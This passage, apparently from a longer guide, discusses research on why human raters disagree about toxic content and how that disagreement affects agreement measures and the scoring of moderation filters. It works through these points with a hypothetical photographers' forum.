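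People can disagree about whether a post is offensive because they define the word differently. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives the example of a post that criticised men who call their girlfriends degrading names, and repeated the names. Two people rated it offensive and three did not. The post is offensive if the word means containing offensive words, but not if it means insulting someone.

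People who share a definition may still judge the same text differently. Zhang and Çöltekin also describe a tweet joking that Trump must love April Fools' Day, the one day of the year when fake news is acceptable. Six raters split evenly over it. Some probably saw contempt for a politician, and others an ordinary political joke. A rater's politics could affect the rating, and so could their views on how much respect a president deserves.

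The wording of a comment only partly predicts how much people will disagree about whether it is toxic. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to estimate from the text alone how widely people's ratings would vary. Across three datasets, the estimates correlated with the real variation at roughly 0.3 to 0.45. Better models might predict more of the variation, but some of it must come from the raters.

### Do identity and attitudes matter?

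Kumar and colleagues asked each participant to rate 20 comments and answer questions about their background, beliefs and experience of harassment. They then estimated how each factor changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
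| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |
| Woman | Man | No significant difference |

Odds are the chance of flagging a comment divided by the chance of not flagging it. Suppose a person who isn't LGBTQ+ flags 30% of comments, so their odds are 0.43. An otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person would have odds of 0.70, which means flagging about 41% of comments. This difference is enough to change many majority votes among five people, but the groups still overlap a lot.

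The sample is large, and the differences don't depend on a handful of unusual comments. The figures on past experience are less reliable because participants answered those questions after rating the comments. Having just read an insult from 4chan may have affected what they remembered about their own lives.

A person's background is only a rough guide to what they believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs directly. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing, and five used African American English, a group of dialects that people and classifiers often mistake for offensive language. The participants also filled in questionnaires about free speech, racism, tradition and other subjects.

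Ratings of the anti-Black posts varied a lot with participants' beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation between people), and people who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful found them more racist (a correlation of 0.53). Ratings differed much less by race. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.59 for white participants.

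The correlation with racist beliefs is not very surprising, because people seldom call a post racist if they agree with it. One of the posts, for example, asks why there is no white history month, and the scale measures this kind of resentment towards minorities. Sap and colleagues also picked the posts by hand, so the correlation would probably be weaker for ordinary comments. They found the correlation again in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

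More conservative participants rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing as more offensive. In the second study, they also gave higher ratings to posts in African American English. An operator therefore couldn't correct for annotators' politics by raising or lowering everyone's threshold. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither study found that an annotator's race affected their ratings of African American English.

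In most of this research, different people rate different items, which makes groups hard to compare. Aroyo and colleagues avoided that problem in one part of DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In that part, 104 people in the United States, not counting raters removed for carelessness, each judged all 350 conversations. They answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A second part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the United States, each of whom judged only some of the conversations.

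Aroyo and colleagues compared how much the members of each racial group agreed with one another, and found that the ranking of groups depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed significantly more than the others on a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed the most when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. These comparisons don't directly show that race changes a person's answers, because two groups could each agree perfectly among themselves and both give the same labels.

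### Disagreement that fits no group

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, asked how much of the disagreement in these three datasets could be traced to groups of annotators. They treat a comment as polarised if its ratings form two or more separate peaks. They look for any group of at least three annotators whose ratings have a single peak. The group need not share a known trait such as age or race. If no such group exists, they call the polarisation "inherent", because no way of dividing the annotators could explain it.

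If two people rate a comment "not at all toxic", two rate it "moderately toxic" and one rates it "extremely toxic", the polarisation counts as inherent, because any three of them have a gap somewhere between their ratings. If three had chosen "not at all toxic" and two "extremely toxic", the polarisation would not count as inherent, because the three agree.

Some comments in the Kumar et al. and Sap et al. datasets were inherently polarised, but none of the DICES conversations were. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suspect the first two datasets have too few labels per comment, so the group that would explain a split may be missing. They add that the DICES conversations are less polarised anyway.

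The contrast is even less informative than that, because DICES was almost certain to pass the test. If seven or more people choose between yes, no and unsure, at least three must give the same answer, and there is no polarisation among those three. DICES has about 70 or more raters per conversation. The finding therefore shows a limit of having five or six labels per comment, not that identity is unimportant.

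Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then compared real groups with random groups of the same size and found that race and gender explain some of the polarisation, though the effects are modest. In DICES, the statistically significant values lie between −0.13 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a group is no different from a random one. The signs are hard to interpret because the paper's formula and its verbal explanation give them opposite meanings. African American raters also have a negative value in one part of DICES and a positive value in the other.

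Two groups can flag comments as toxic at the same average rate while disagreeing about which comments are toxic. For example, if women find one comment toxic and men don't, and the reverse is true of a second comment, each group has flagged one of the two. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, men and women had similar odds of flagging a random comment, but they may have flagged different comments.

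All this makes small panels hard to interpret. If five members of the photographers' forum split three to two on the manual reply, the founder can't tell whether the split reflects a difference between beginners and regulars or just the opinions of those five people. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their estimates for groups became steadier with more annotators, up to about 20 per comment.

### Different rules or different readings?

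An operator with a custom policy should be careful about using these numbers, because many of the annotators had only a loose definition of toxicity or none. Sap and colleagues deliberately gave no definition because they wanted people's own perceptions, and Kumar and colleagues asked participants for their own definitions. Disagreements in such data therefore mix differences in how people define toxicity with differences in how they judge a comment under the same definition, and an operator needs to keep these apart.

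Suppose a researcher asks five forum members whether "It's on page 12 of the manual" is toxic. Three say no because they count only insults, and two say yes because they count anything that makes a newcomer feel unwelcome. All five have applied their own rule correctly, so the founder could end the disagreement by choosing one of the two rules.

Now suppose all five count as toxic whatever makes a newcomer feel unwelcome, but they still split three to two because they interpret the reply's tone differently. Choosing a rule won't resolve this disagreement, since they already share one. The labels are the same in both cases, and so is any coefficient a researcher calculates from them.

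The effects of identity and attitudes are ambiguous in the same way. Religious participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues were especially likely to label toxic comments as profane or threatening. Perhaps many of them count swearing as toxic, in which case a policy that says whether swearing is allowed would remove much of the difference. Clearer wording would probably help less with racist remarks, because someone who denies that racial inequality exists may apply even a detailed ban differently from someone who doesn't.

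Disagreement also depends on the subject. These datasets are full of comments about race, religion and party politics, on which people hold strong views. There is no particular reason to expect the same pattern for a rule about refunds or about how to answer a question on loading film.

Three of the projects, TRuST, AfriHate and the Twitter study, did give annotators detailed guidance. The Twitter annotators all applied one written policy and still had a kappa of only 0.50, so a policy doesn't guarantee high agreement. Agreement might have been far lower without the policy, but nobody labelled the same tweets without it.

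## Does a written policy make people agree?

The Twitter study had no comparison group, but Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment that did. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20 that differed only in their instructions, and had everyone mark the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

### Three sets of instructions

The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed guidelines and a request to set their feelings aside. The control group answered the same question as the second, but had only a short definition: abuse that targets a protected group, or targets people for belonging to one.

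| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Report your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Guidelines | Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The control group answered a question about criteria instead of feelings, but agreed no more than the people who gave their own opinions, so the change of question didn't by itself increase agreement. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets divided them, which suggests that people with a short definition fill the gaps with their own views. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites another hate speech study in which a definition did little for agreement. The photographers' rule against "replies that talk down to beginners" is even shorter than the control group's definition, so it will probably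 do little for agreement too.

The control isn't perfect, because the prompt for the guidelines group also asked for objective judgments, while the control group's prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, did not. That request is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.63 in kappa, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the guidelines.

Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tweets from an older dataset, using only those on which the original three annotators had split two to one. That makes the 0.78 more impressive. It also means that people with no guidelines would probably agree more on ordinary tweets than the two low kappas suggest.

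The larger uncertainty is whether other policies would work as well. Twenty people per group were enough to show that these guidelines worked on these tweets, but the experiment covered only one topic and one set of guidelines, so an operator can't use it to predict how much agreement a typical policy would produce. Twitter's own policy produced much less agreement, though on very different tweets. The crowd workers also judged short, isolated texts, while moderators deal with long threads and people they know.

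### Moderators who reverse one another

*The Gray Area* studies people who enforce real rules, using the public logs of 24 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities. The logs contain 4.27 million approvals and removals made by 783 people and 67 bots over the five years ending in November 2022. The study counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all actions.

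The paper says one case in seven was disputed, which is too high. Every dispute takes at least two actions, so at most 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or about 8%, can have been disputed.

It is unclear how many of these disputes were between people. According to the paper, 53.86% of the actions in disputed cases come from cases that involved only humans. But when it sorts disputes by their first and last moderator, 87% start with a bot and end with a human, and only 7.79% start with one human and end with another. If both figures describe the same disputes, those between humans must average at least 27 actions each, which is hard to believe because a dispute needs only two. The paper doesn't reconcile the figures, so 53.86% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of disputes in which people disagreed with each other.

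In a typical reversal, a bot removes a comment and a human restores it. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, while humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. Many of the bots' removals came from crude keyword filters. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string used to enforce a ban on transgender topics. A moderator who restores that comment is correcting a filter's error, and may understand the rule exactly as every other moderator does.

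When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the second moderator had served an average of 51 days longer than the first. *The Gray Area* interprets this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. It could also reflect authority, since a new moderator who thinks a senior one is wrong may keep quiet. But 51 days is a small gap among people whose start dates span 13 years.

Disputes were more common for some rules than for others. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed comments but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Harassment and brigading (when users of one subreddit go to another to manipulate its discussions) also made up a larger share of the disputed comments, while spam and formatting violations made up a larger share of the undisputed ones. This makes sense because anyone can check whether a comment is too short, but a moderator has to guess the writer's intent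 to recognise trolling. The breakdown covers only the minority of comments that had a usable reason in the log.

The overall rate probably doesn't apply to Reddit as a whole, because the subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and most deal with politics or other controversial subjects. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the entire thread under review, so an approval or removal isn't always a judgment about a comment.

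The logs also omit many disagreements, because a dispute appears only if a second moderator looks at the comment and acts on it. If one moderator removes a comment that every colleague would have kept, and none of them sees it, the case counts as undisputed.

### Disagreements that nobody notices

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight Reddit moderators about how their teams handle such cases. Five thought disagreements were rare, and some of them credited clear rules or a small team. But a moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a debating community, pointed out that moderators very rarely find out about one another's decisions. All eight had taken steps to prevent disagreements, such as asking a colleague in a private chat or discussing a new rule before introducing it. One moderator, though, was content to agree "enough" with a colleague, because building consensus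 takes time that volunteers may not have.

Moderators sometimes disagree when they judge the same comments. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular subreddit in which moderators had a kappa of 0.46 and disagreed on 29% of removed posts. That study is almost certainly Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019), *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse*, because Koshy and colleagues attribute the same kappa to it, along with a disagreement rate of 23% over all comments that two moderators had reviewed. A thesis from the same project, Lucas (2019), *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*, says the subreddit was Reddit's science community, where moderators try to keep the scientific standard high. Koshy and colleagues also give a disagreement rate for moderators of r/ChangeMyView, but it is 13% in one place and 16% in another.

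Venire is a tool for finding these cases before one person decides them. A model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would rule on a new comment, and Venire recommends a panel if they are likely to disagree. A comment sent to a panel stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, each without seeing how the others voted, and the majority decides the outcome.

To test the model, Koshy and colleagues had 34 crowd workers apply r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2, which bans rudeness and hostility towards other users. The workers read a condensed version of the subreddit's detailed guidelines for this rule and practised on three examples. They then judged comments that users had reported, and predicted whether at least five of six other workers would agree on each one.

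The workers' predictions were right 62% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the comments failed to produce that much agreement, so someone who predicted agreement every time would have been right about 61% of the time. The workers had little idea which cases other people would see differently, which means an operator can't rely on reviewers to flag contested cases.

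The 39% also shows that detailed guidelines don't always work as well as they did for Röttger and colleagues. The comparison puts Rule 2 at a slight disadvantage, since reported comments are harder than average and the workers saw only a summary. But Röttger and colleagues also used hard cases and inexperienced people.

### Why detailed rules leave cases open

H. L. A. Hart, who imagined the game of scorer's discretion, used a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park to explain why rules don't settle every case. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra.

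Part of the problem is language, because a word like "vehicle" has standard uses and many doubtful ones. But Hart also thought that the people who write rules can't foresee every case, and so haven't decided what they want in all of them. Whether to allow a toy car with an electric motor is a choice between peace in the park and the pleasure of the children who play there. The people who wrote the rule may never have considered that choice. If so, reading the rule closely won't show what they wanted, because they hadn't decided.

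On the photographers' forum, "If loading a camera is too hard for you, stick to your phone" is in the core of the rule, while "It's on page 12 of the manual" is in the penumbra. Suppose the founder adds the guideline "A reply talks down to beginners if it implies that their question wasn't worth asking." This covers "Did you even try searching?", but members can still disagree about what a bare page number implies. The founder then adds that a page reference with no friendly words is a violation. That settles the manual reply, but if somebody posts "Page 12 :)", members have to decide whether a smiley counts as a friendly word.

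Each new definition contains words that have borderline cases of their own. The guidelines for r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2 are detailed, but moderators still have to judge whether a comment contains "excessive passive-aggression". A moderator who tried Venire hesitated over a comment that called another user a Marxist, because some people would take it as an insult and others wouldn't mind. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can only come close to giving a clear verdict on every possible item, and that annotators have to use their own judgment on the rest.

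A detailed policy is still worth writing. The guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' experiment evidently resolved disagreement about most of the tweets that had divided people. The photographers could likewise agree on how to treat the kinds of reply they see every week, as long as they expect new kinds to cause disagreement.

### Splitting a rule into yes/no questions

Before adding detail to the rule, the founder needs to know which part people disagree about. Separate questions about each reply can show this when a single label doesn't. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which experts break each category into yes/no questions and several annotators answer every question for every item.

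Suppose the founder splits the forum's rule into two questions and has five reviewers answer both for the same 100 replies. (The counts are invented.)

| Question | Replies with at least one yes | All five say yes | Two or three say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply insult the beginner's ability? | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Does it imply that the beginner should have known the answer? | 25 | 6 | 14 |

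The reviewers agree on what an insult is but disagree about what a reply implies. The manual reply is typical, with no votes on the first question and three on the second. The founder now knows that writing a longer definition of "insult" would be a waste of effort.

Rair and colleagues look mainly at items that at least one annotator, or some higher minimum number, marked yes, because agreement on the items nobody marked yes can hide disagreement about the rest. On the second question in the table, the reviewers were unanimous about 81 replies, but for 75 of those they all said no. At least one reviewer saw the implication in 25 replies, and all of them saw it in only 6 of those.

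The method also checks whether criteria overlap. For two criteria A and B, it calculates:

overlap from A to B = items where both A and B got a yes / items where A got a yes

Suppose 9 replies got at least one yes on each question. The overlap from the first question to the second is 9/10, or 0.90, and in the other direction it is 9/25, or 0.36. Nearly every insult also implies that the beginner should have known better, but most replies that imply this aren't insults. The founder could therefore treat insults as the clear cases of a broader offence. Overlap does more harm when each item can have only one label, because a reviewer who sees two violations has to pick one.

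Rair and colleagues tried their method on sales claims in commercial documents, which experts had sorted into three categories with three criteria each. The unstable votes were concentrated in a few criteria, and nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. The calculations do not depend on the subject, so they can also be applied to forum arguments, even though these are very different from procurement documents.

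These counts show which question the reviewers disagree on, but not whether the disagreement comes from the question's wording or from how they interpret the reply. The founder could rewrite the question and ask new reviewers. If they still split the same way after a few rewrites, the wording probably isn't the problem. Like any checklist, the separate questions may also produce harsher verdicts than the original rule.

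### Does agreement show that the labels are right?

If every item has one correct label under the policy, two reviewers can't both be right unless they agree. If they disagree on 23% of comments, as in the science community, their average error rate is at least 11.5%, because one of them is wrong each time. Agreement is also some evidence that the rule works, because people who independently reach the same verdict were probably guided by the same text. Users also benefit when the outcome doesn't depend on which moderator sees their post. The r/ChangeMyView moderator thought that people of different political views would stop taking part if they didn't feel they were "getting a fair shake".

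But reviewers can always agree and still be wrong. Two copies of the filter that searches for "tren" would have a kappa of 1, and both would remove the comment about being "entrenched". People can share errors too, especially if they have similar backgrounds or learned the rule from the same person. Röttger and colleagues warn that implicit biases may persist even under explicit guidelines, and recommend diverse annotators even when everyone has to apply one standard.

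Their own experiment shows that annotators can agree well on labels that contradict many earlier ones. If their percentages are ordinary pairwise agreement, the less common label made up about 17% of the guidelines group's labels. The original annotators' majority votes had split the same tweets evenly, 100 hateful and 100 not, so at least roughly a third of the new labels must contradict the old ones. The other two groups' labels were similarly lopsided, so the guidelines weren't the cause. The high kappa is a good reason to trust the new labels as a reading of those guidelines, but it doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech well.

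A team of moderators can also agree with one another without convincing other people. The 2023 survey by Koshy and colleagues cites an analysis of the technology site Slashdot, where moderators who reviewed one another's decisions called 92% of them fair. It also cites a survey of Reddit users whose posts had recently been removed, in which about 60% thought the removal was unfair. The two figures come from different sites, and people are rarely neutral about their own posts.

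The most tempting mistake for an operator is to raise agreement by narrowing the rule. Suppose the photographers' founder looks at the table of votes, drops the troublesome second question and bans only insults to a beginner's ability. All five reviewers now agree on 99 of the 100 replies, but the new rule catches only 9 of the 20 replies the founder originally wanted removed. A filter that matched the reviewers' votes would get a nearly perfect score and still let through the other 11.

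The legal scholar Lon Fuller made a similar objection to Hart. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Everyone can agree that the truck is a vehicle, but the rule against vehicles probably wasn't meant to keep out memorials. Röttger and colleagues had no operator whose intentions they could compare with their labels, so their experiment can't show how often guidelines lead people to agree on labels the operator didn't intend. The risk seems greatest when people choose policies for the agreement they produce, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did for CoPE, because rules about visible features produce agreement more easily than rules about tone.

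The founder may reasonably prefer a narrow, predictable ban on insults to a broad rule that members find arbitrary. But to make that choice knowingly, the founder needs to keep the original 20 verdicts and check the new labels against them.

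## What happens to a filter's score when each person's view counts?

If six members out of ten say that "It's on page 12 of the manual" breaks the photographers' rule, an ordinary test set records only the label "violation". A filter that flags the reply gets full marks, even though four members disagree. In 2021 Gordon and colleagues proposed scoring a filter against each person's view instead. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, first tries to discount labels that people gave by accident, for example through inattention.

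### From repeated answers to a flip rate

A person's primary label is the one they would give most often if they judged the same item attentively many times, with no memory of their earlier answers. The flip rate, f, is the probability that any single label differs from it. When somebody labels an item twice and gives different answers, one of the two must be a flip. This happens with probability 2f(1 − f). If r is the observed rate of self-contradiction, then:

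f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If members contradict themselves 18% of the time, then f = (1 − √0.64)/2 = 0.10. This is slightly more than half of 18% because a person who flips their answer both times looks consistent.

The next step corrects the observed split. A "violation" label comes either from someone who holds that view and didn't flip, or from someone who holds the opposite view and did. If p is the observed share of a label and p* is the share of people whose primary label it is, then p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f, which gives:

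p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

For the manual reply, (0.60 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.625, so the 60/40 split becomes 62.5/37.5. The correction is small here but grows quickly as people become less consistent:

| Self-contradiction | Flip rate | Corrected 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60/40 |
| 18% | 0.10 | 62.5/37.5 |
| 32% | 0.20 | 67/33 |
| 42% | 0.30 | 75/25 |
| 48% | 0.40 | 100/0 |

In the last row, people flip so often that a group in full agreement would be expected to produce a 60/40 split.

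Few datasets have enough repeats to calculate a flip rate for each item, so Gordon and colleagues pool items with similar levels of disagreement. The toxicity dataset they use, published by Jigsaw, has 1.8 million comments and about 100,000 repeated labels. For comments that 55% to 60% of people had called toxic, the self-contradiction rate was 29.1%. That implies a flip rate of 0.176, and correcting for it turns a 60/40 split into about 65/35.

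### The best possible filter

A filter gives one verdict per item, so it can't match everyone's view when people disagree. Flagging the manual reply matches 62.5% of people, which is the most any verdict can match. Disagreement alone limits a filter's accuracy to the score of an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that always picks the majority view.

Suppose everyone condemns the reply about sticking to your phone and everyone accepts the friendly one about the pinned guide. The oracle's accuracy over the three replies is then (100 + 100 + 62.5)/3 = 87.5%. A filter that differs only in passing the manual reply gets (100 + 100 + 37.5)/3, or 79.2%. Against majority labels, the two would score 100% and 67%. The gap shrinks from 33 points to 8 because either verdict on the manual reply matches some people's views and contradicts others'.

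An operator can calculate the oracle's score before choosing a filter, because the calculation needs only labels. Gordon and colleagues suggest doing this on a small pilot set. If the oracle scores poorly, a better model won't help, and the operator may need a clearer question or a different way of handling contested items.

### The 2021 results

Gordon and colleagues calculated oracle scores for five tasks. An oracle scores 100% on all of them against majority labels. The table shows its scores when every label counts, before and after the correction for flips.

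| Task | Measure | All labels | Flips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the comment toxic? | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Is the article credible? | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| How adult is the web page? | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Which meaning does the word have? | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What object is in the picture? | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random scores get 0.5.

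The toxicity scores of .95 and .73 in the paper's abstract belong to different classifiers, although the abstract describes the change as a correction. The .95 is the ordinary score of the best published model, while .73 is the oracle's adjusted score. The paper also reports both kinds of score for a single real model, built on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. Its ROC AUC fell from .973 to .726, a slightly larger drop.

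The oracle's recall on toxicity was only 0.494, so about half of the "toxic" verdicts, after correction, came from people who were outvoted on the comment. Those comments count as harmless in an ordinary test set.

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, but this is true only of accuracy. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 1, and even their real model's recall of 0.499 was slightly higher than the oracle's. A filter can also beat the oracle's ROC AUC. For example, if nine of ten people object to one reply, four to a second and none to a third, the oracle flags only the first and gets a ROC AUC of 0.82. A filter that scores the replies 0.9, 0.4 and 0 gets 0.91, because it ranks the disputed reply above the harmless one. The ROC AUC of 0.73 is therefore not a limit on how well a model can rank toxic comments.

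Removing flips changed the object recognition score by just one point, and 91.1% is still well short of 100%. Most of the shortfall presumably isn't a difference of opinion, since a blurry cat is a cat whatever people call it. But if someone consistently mistakes it for a dog, "dog" is their primary label, so the method keeps that mistake and removes only inconsistent ones.

These oracle scores depend on the annotators, the items and the question, so better models since 2021 don't make them obsolete. But they are harder to estimate than the decimals suggest. If opinion on a comment is evenly divided and only three people label it, the oracle will appear to satisfy 75% of people on average, when the true figure is 50%. The toxicity dataset had 4 to 10 labels per comment, so its oracle score was probably inflated too.

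Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, used a related way of removing noise to estimate what share of a classifier's errors was unavoidable, given how much people disagree. For an emotion classifier tested on comments with about 3.4 annotators each, the estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. (A share above 100% is impossible, so at least some of the methods must overestimate it.) For a classifier of offensive comments, the estimates ranged from 41% to 64%. After further checks, Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of the emotion classifier's errors were unavoidable. Disagreement clearly limits accuracy, but an operator with three labels per item can't say precisely by how much.

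### How often do people contradict themselves?

Researchers rarely check whether annotators would give the same item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found only 56 papers that reported this, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. They then had 16 crowd workers label 50 disputed items from each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later. For offensive language, people repeated their own label 74.4% of the time, only slightly more often than two different people agreed (68.3%).

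If flips are random and equally common on every item, as the deconvolution assumes, two people's primary labels would differ on only about 12.5% of the items, even though their observed labels differed on 31.7%. Most of the apparent disagreement would then be inconsistency. This estimate is unreliable because the sample was tiny, the items were unusually difficult and some workers may not have been paying attention. But it shows why an operator shouldn't treat every minority label as a settled opinion.

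The time between the two labels also affects the flip rate. In most of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, people saw the repeated item in the same session, when they might remember their first answer, which makes the flip rate look too low. After a few months, some contradictions will be real changes of mind, like the founder's between June and September, and the flip rate will look too high.

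A more serious problem is that flips may not be random. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into passages and label each passage's role in the plot, three times over several months. Many labels changed, and in two of the myths the changes followed a pattern in which the expert tended to start the same label one step earlier or later than before. The study covers one person on a very different task, so it provides little direct evidence about toxicity. But a moderator who is stricter on some days could similarly change their verdict on every borderline reply at once.

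Flips can also go mainly in one direction, in which case the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose half the members think the manual reply is a violation, but they read quickly and miss it one time in five. The other half never slip. The labels will be 40% "violation" and 60% "fine", and members will contradict themselves 16% of the time. The formulas turn this into roughly 38% and 62%, which is further from the true 50/50 split, because they always enlarge the majority, even when slips created it.

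Gordon and colleagues tested their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times. They treated that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The deconvolution closed 27% of the gap between the oracle's accuracy on the raw labels and its accuracy on the primary labels, and 36% of the same gap in ROC AUC.

### When nobody labelled anything twice

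Unless the same people label an item more than once, their labels don't show why they disagree. If ten members split five to five, they might be two camps with firm opinions, ten people who are all guessing, or ten people who have no view but are made to choose by the form. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous yes/no labels can't distinguish these cases, however many labels are collected. Repeated labels identify the camps, because their members give the same answer again. Identifying people who have no view requires another option, such as "can't tell". The paper is about choosing between two AI responses, but the same reasoning applies to any forced choice between two labels.

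For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues arrange the labels in a grid of items and annotators and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique that recommender systems use to predict which films a customer will like. SVD predicts each person's label from the labels of people with similar habits, and the method counts a label as a flip when it differs from the prediction. Someone with consistent but unusual views will therefore seem careless, which is a flaw in a method meant to make every view count.

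Where both estimates were available, SVD gave higher average flip rates than repeated labels did, at 0.163 versus 0.122 for toxicity and 0.226 versus 0.054 for adult content. A higher flip rate removes more dissent and makes the oracle look better, and its ROC AUC on toxicity rose from .73 to .81. The credibility result in the table is the least trustworthy of the five because it depends entirely on SVD, with 26 people and 50 articles.

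The word-meaning result raises further doubts about SVD. Its average flip rate was 0.10, yet 98.7% of labels matched the majority. If people really flipped one label in ten, no more than 90% could have matched. (The two figures might be compatible if the average gives extra weight to the few disputed items.)

A language model can also estimate consistency. *ARTICLE*, by Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, does this through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. But the operator of a small forum can more simply show people some of the same replies again after a few weeks.

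### Is a member's dissent the filter's mistake?

The deconvolution measures what share of people agree with a filter's decisions. For a rule against "content our members would find insulting", that is close to what the operator wants to know, provided the annotators are members. For a rule that the founder defines, a filter can score poorly because people disagree with the founder's choices. The photographers' stricter rule bans sending beginners elsewhere, so a filter that flags the friendly reply about the pinned guide is applying the rule correctly. But if 95% of members would keep that reply, the filter's adjusted accuracy on it is 5%.

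Large platforms give frontline reviewers little discretion, as Chakrabarti and colleagues observed, so a reviewer who dislikes a policy still has to follow it. It seems fair to hold a filter to the same standard. Gordon and colleagues could reply that users experience the decision regardless of the rule behind it, and that an operator should know how many will object. Both compliance and objections are reasonable to measure, but the number of objections doesn't show whether the filter followed the policy. That number also isn't neutral, because giving each annotator one vote disadvantages minorities, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge.

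An operator can apply the same formulas to a different pool of reviewers. Suppose the founder adds a guideline that an accurate pointer to the answer is acceptable, however brief, and trains ten reviewers to apply it. Nine of the ten now label the manual reply "fine". The reviewers contradict themselves 9.5% of the time, so their flip rate is 0.05, and the corrected share for "fine" is (0.90 − 0.05)/0.90, or 94.4%.

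| Pool | Observed "fine" | Flip rate | Corrected "fine" | Score for passing the reply | Score for flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members, own opinion | 40% | 0.10 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Trained reviewers, written rule | 90% | 0.05 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 5.6% |

The best verdict for one pool is the worst for the other. Among the reviewers, the leftover 5.6% is about half a person. This only means that the formula doesn't show whether the one reviewer who disagreed made a mistake, which the founder can find out by asking them.

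*Hatemoji* (2021) did this with 3,930 test cases for hate expressed through emoji. Three trained annotators labelled every case, and the researchers interviewed them individually about the 289 that had caused disagreement or seemed unrealistic. The researchers replaced 119 of these because they were ambiguous or unrealistic. A large crowd would require too many interviews, which is why statistical corrections are attractive there. With a small team, an operator can measure primary labels directly by having each reviewer judge the contested replies three times, some weeks apart, and taking the most frequent answer.

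Consistent reviewers may still disagree with one another. The annotators for *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, relabelled a tenth of the data and agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.89, but they agreed less with one another, with alphas of 0.64 to 0.71. If abuse was about equally common in the relabelled sample, self-contradiction accounts for roughly a third of the disagreement between them, compared with about four-fifths for the crowd workers who judged offensive language. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that pairs of ConvAbuse annotators disagreed on 15.6% of labels. By the same formulas, their primary labels would still differ on about 12%, so asking them to be more careful would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

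## How can a filter be scored without a single correct label?

Reviewers still label some items differently after correcting their slips. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) argues that differing labels can each be valid and that people who build datasets should preserve them, a view called perspectivism.

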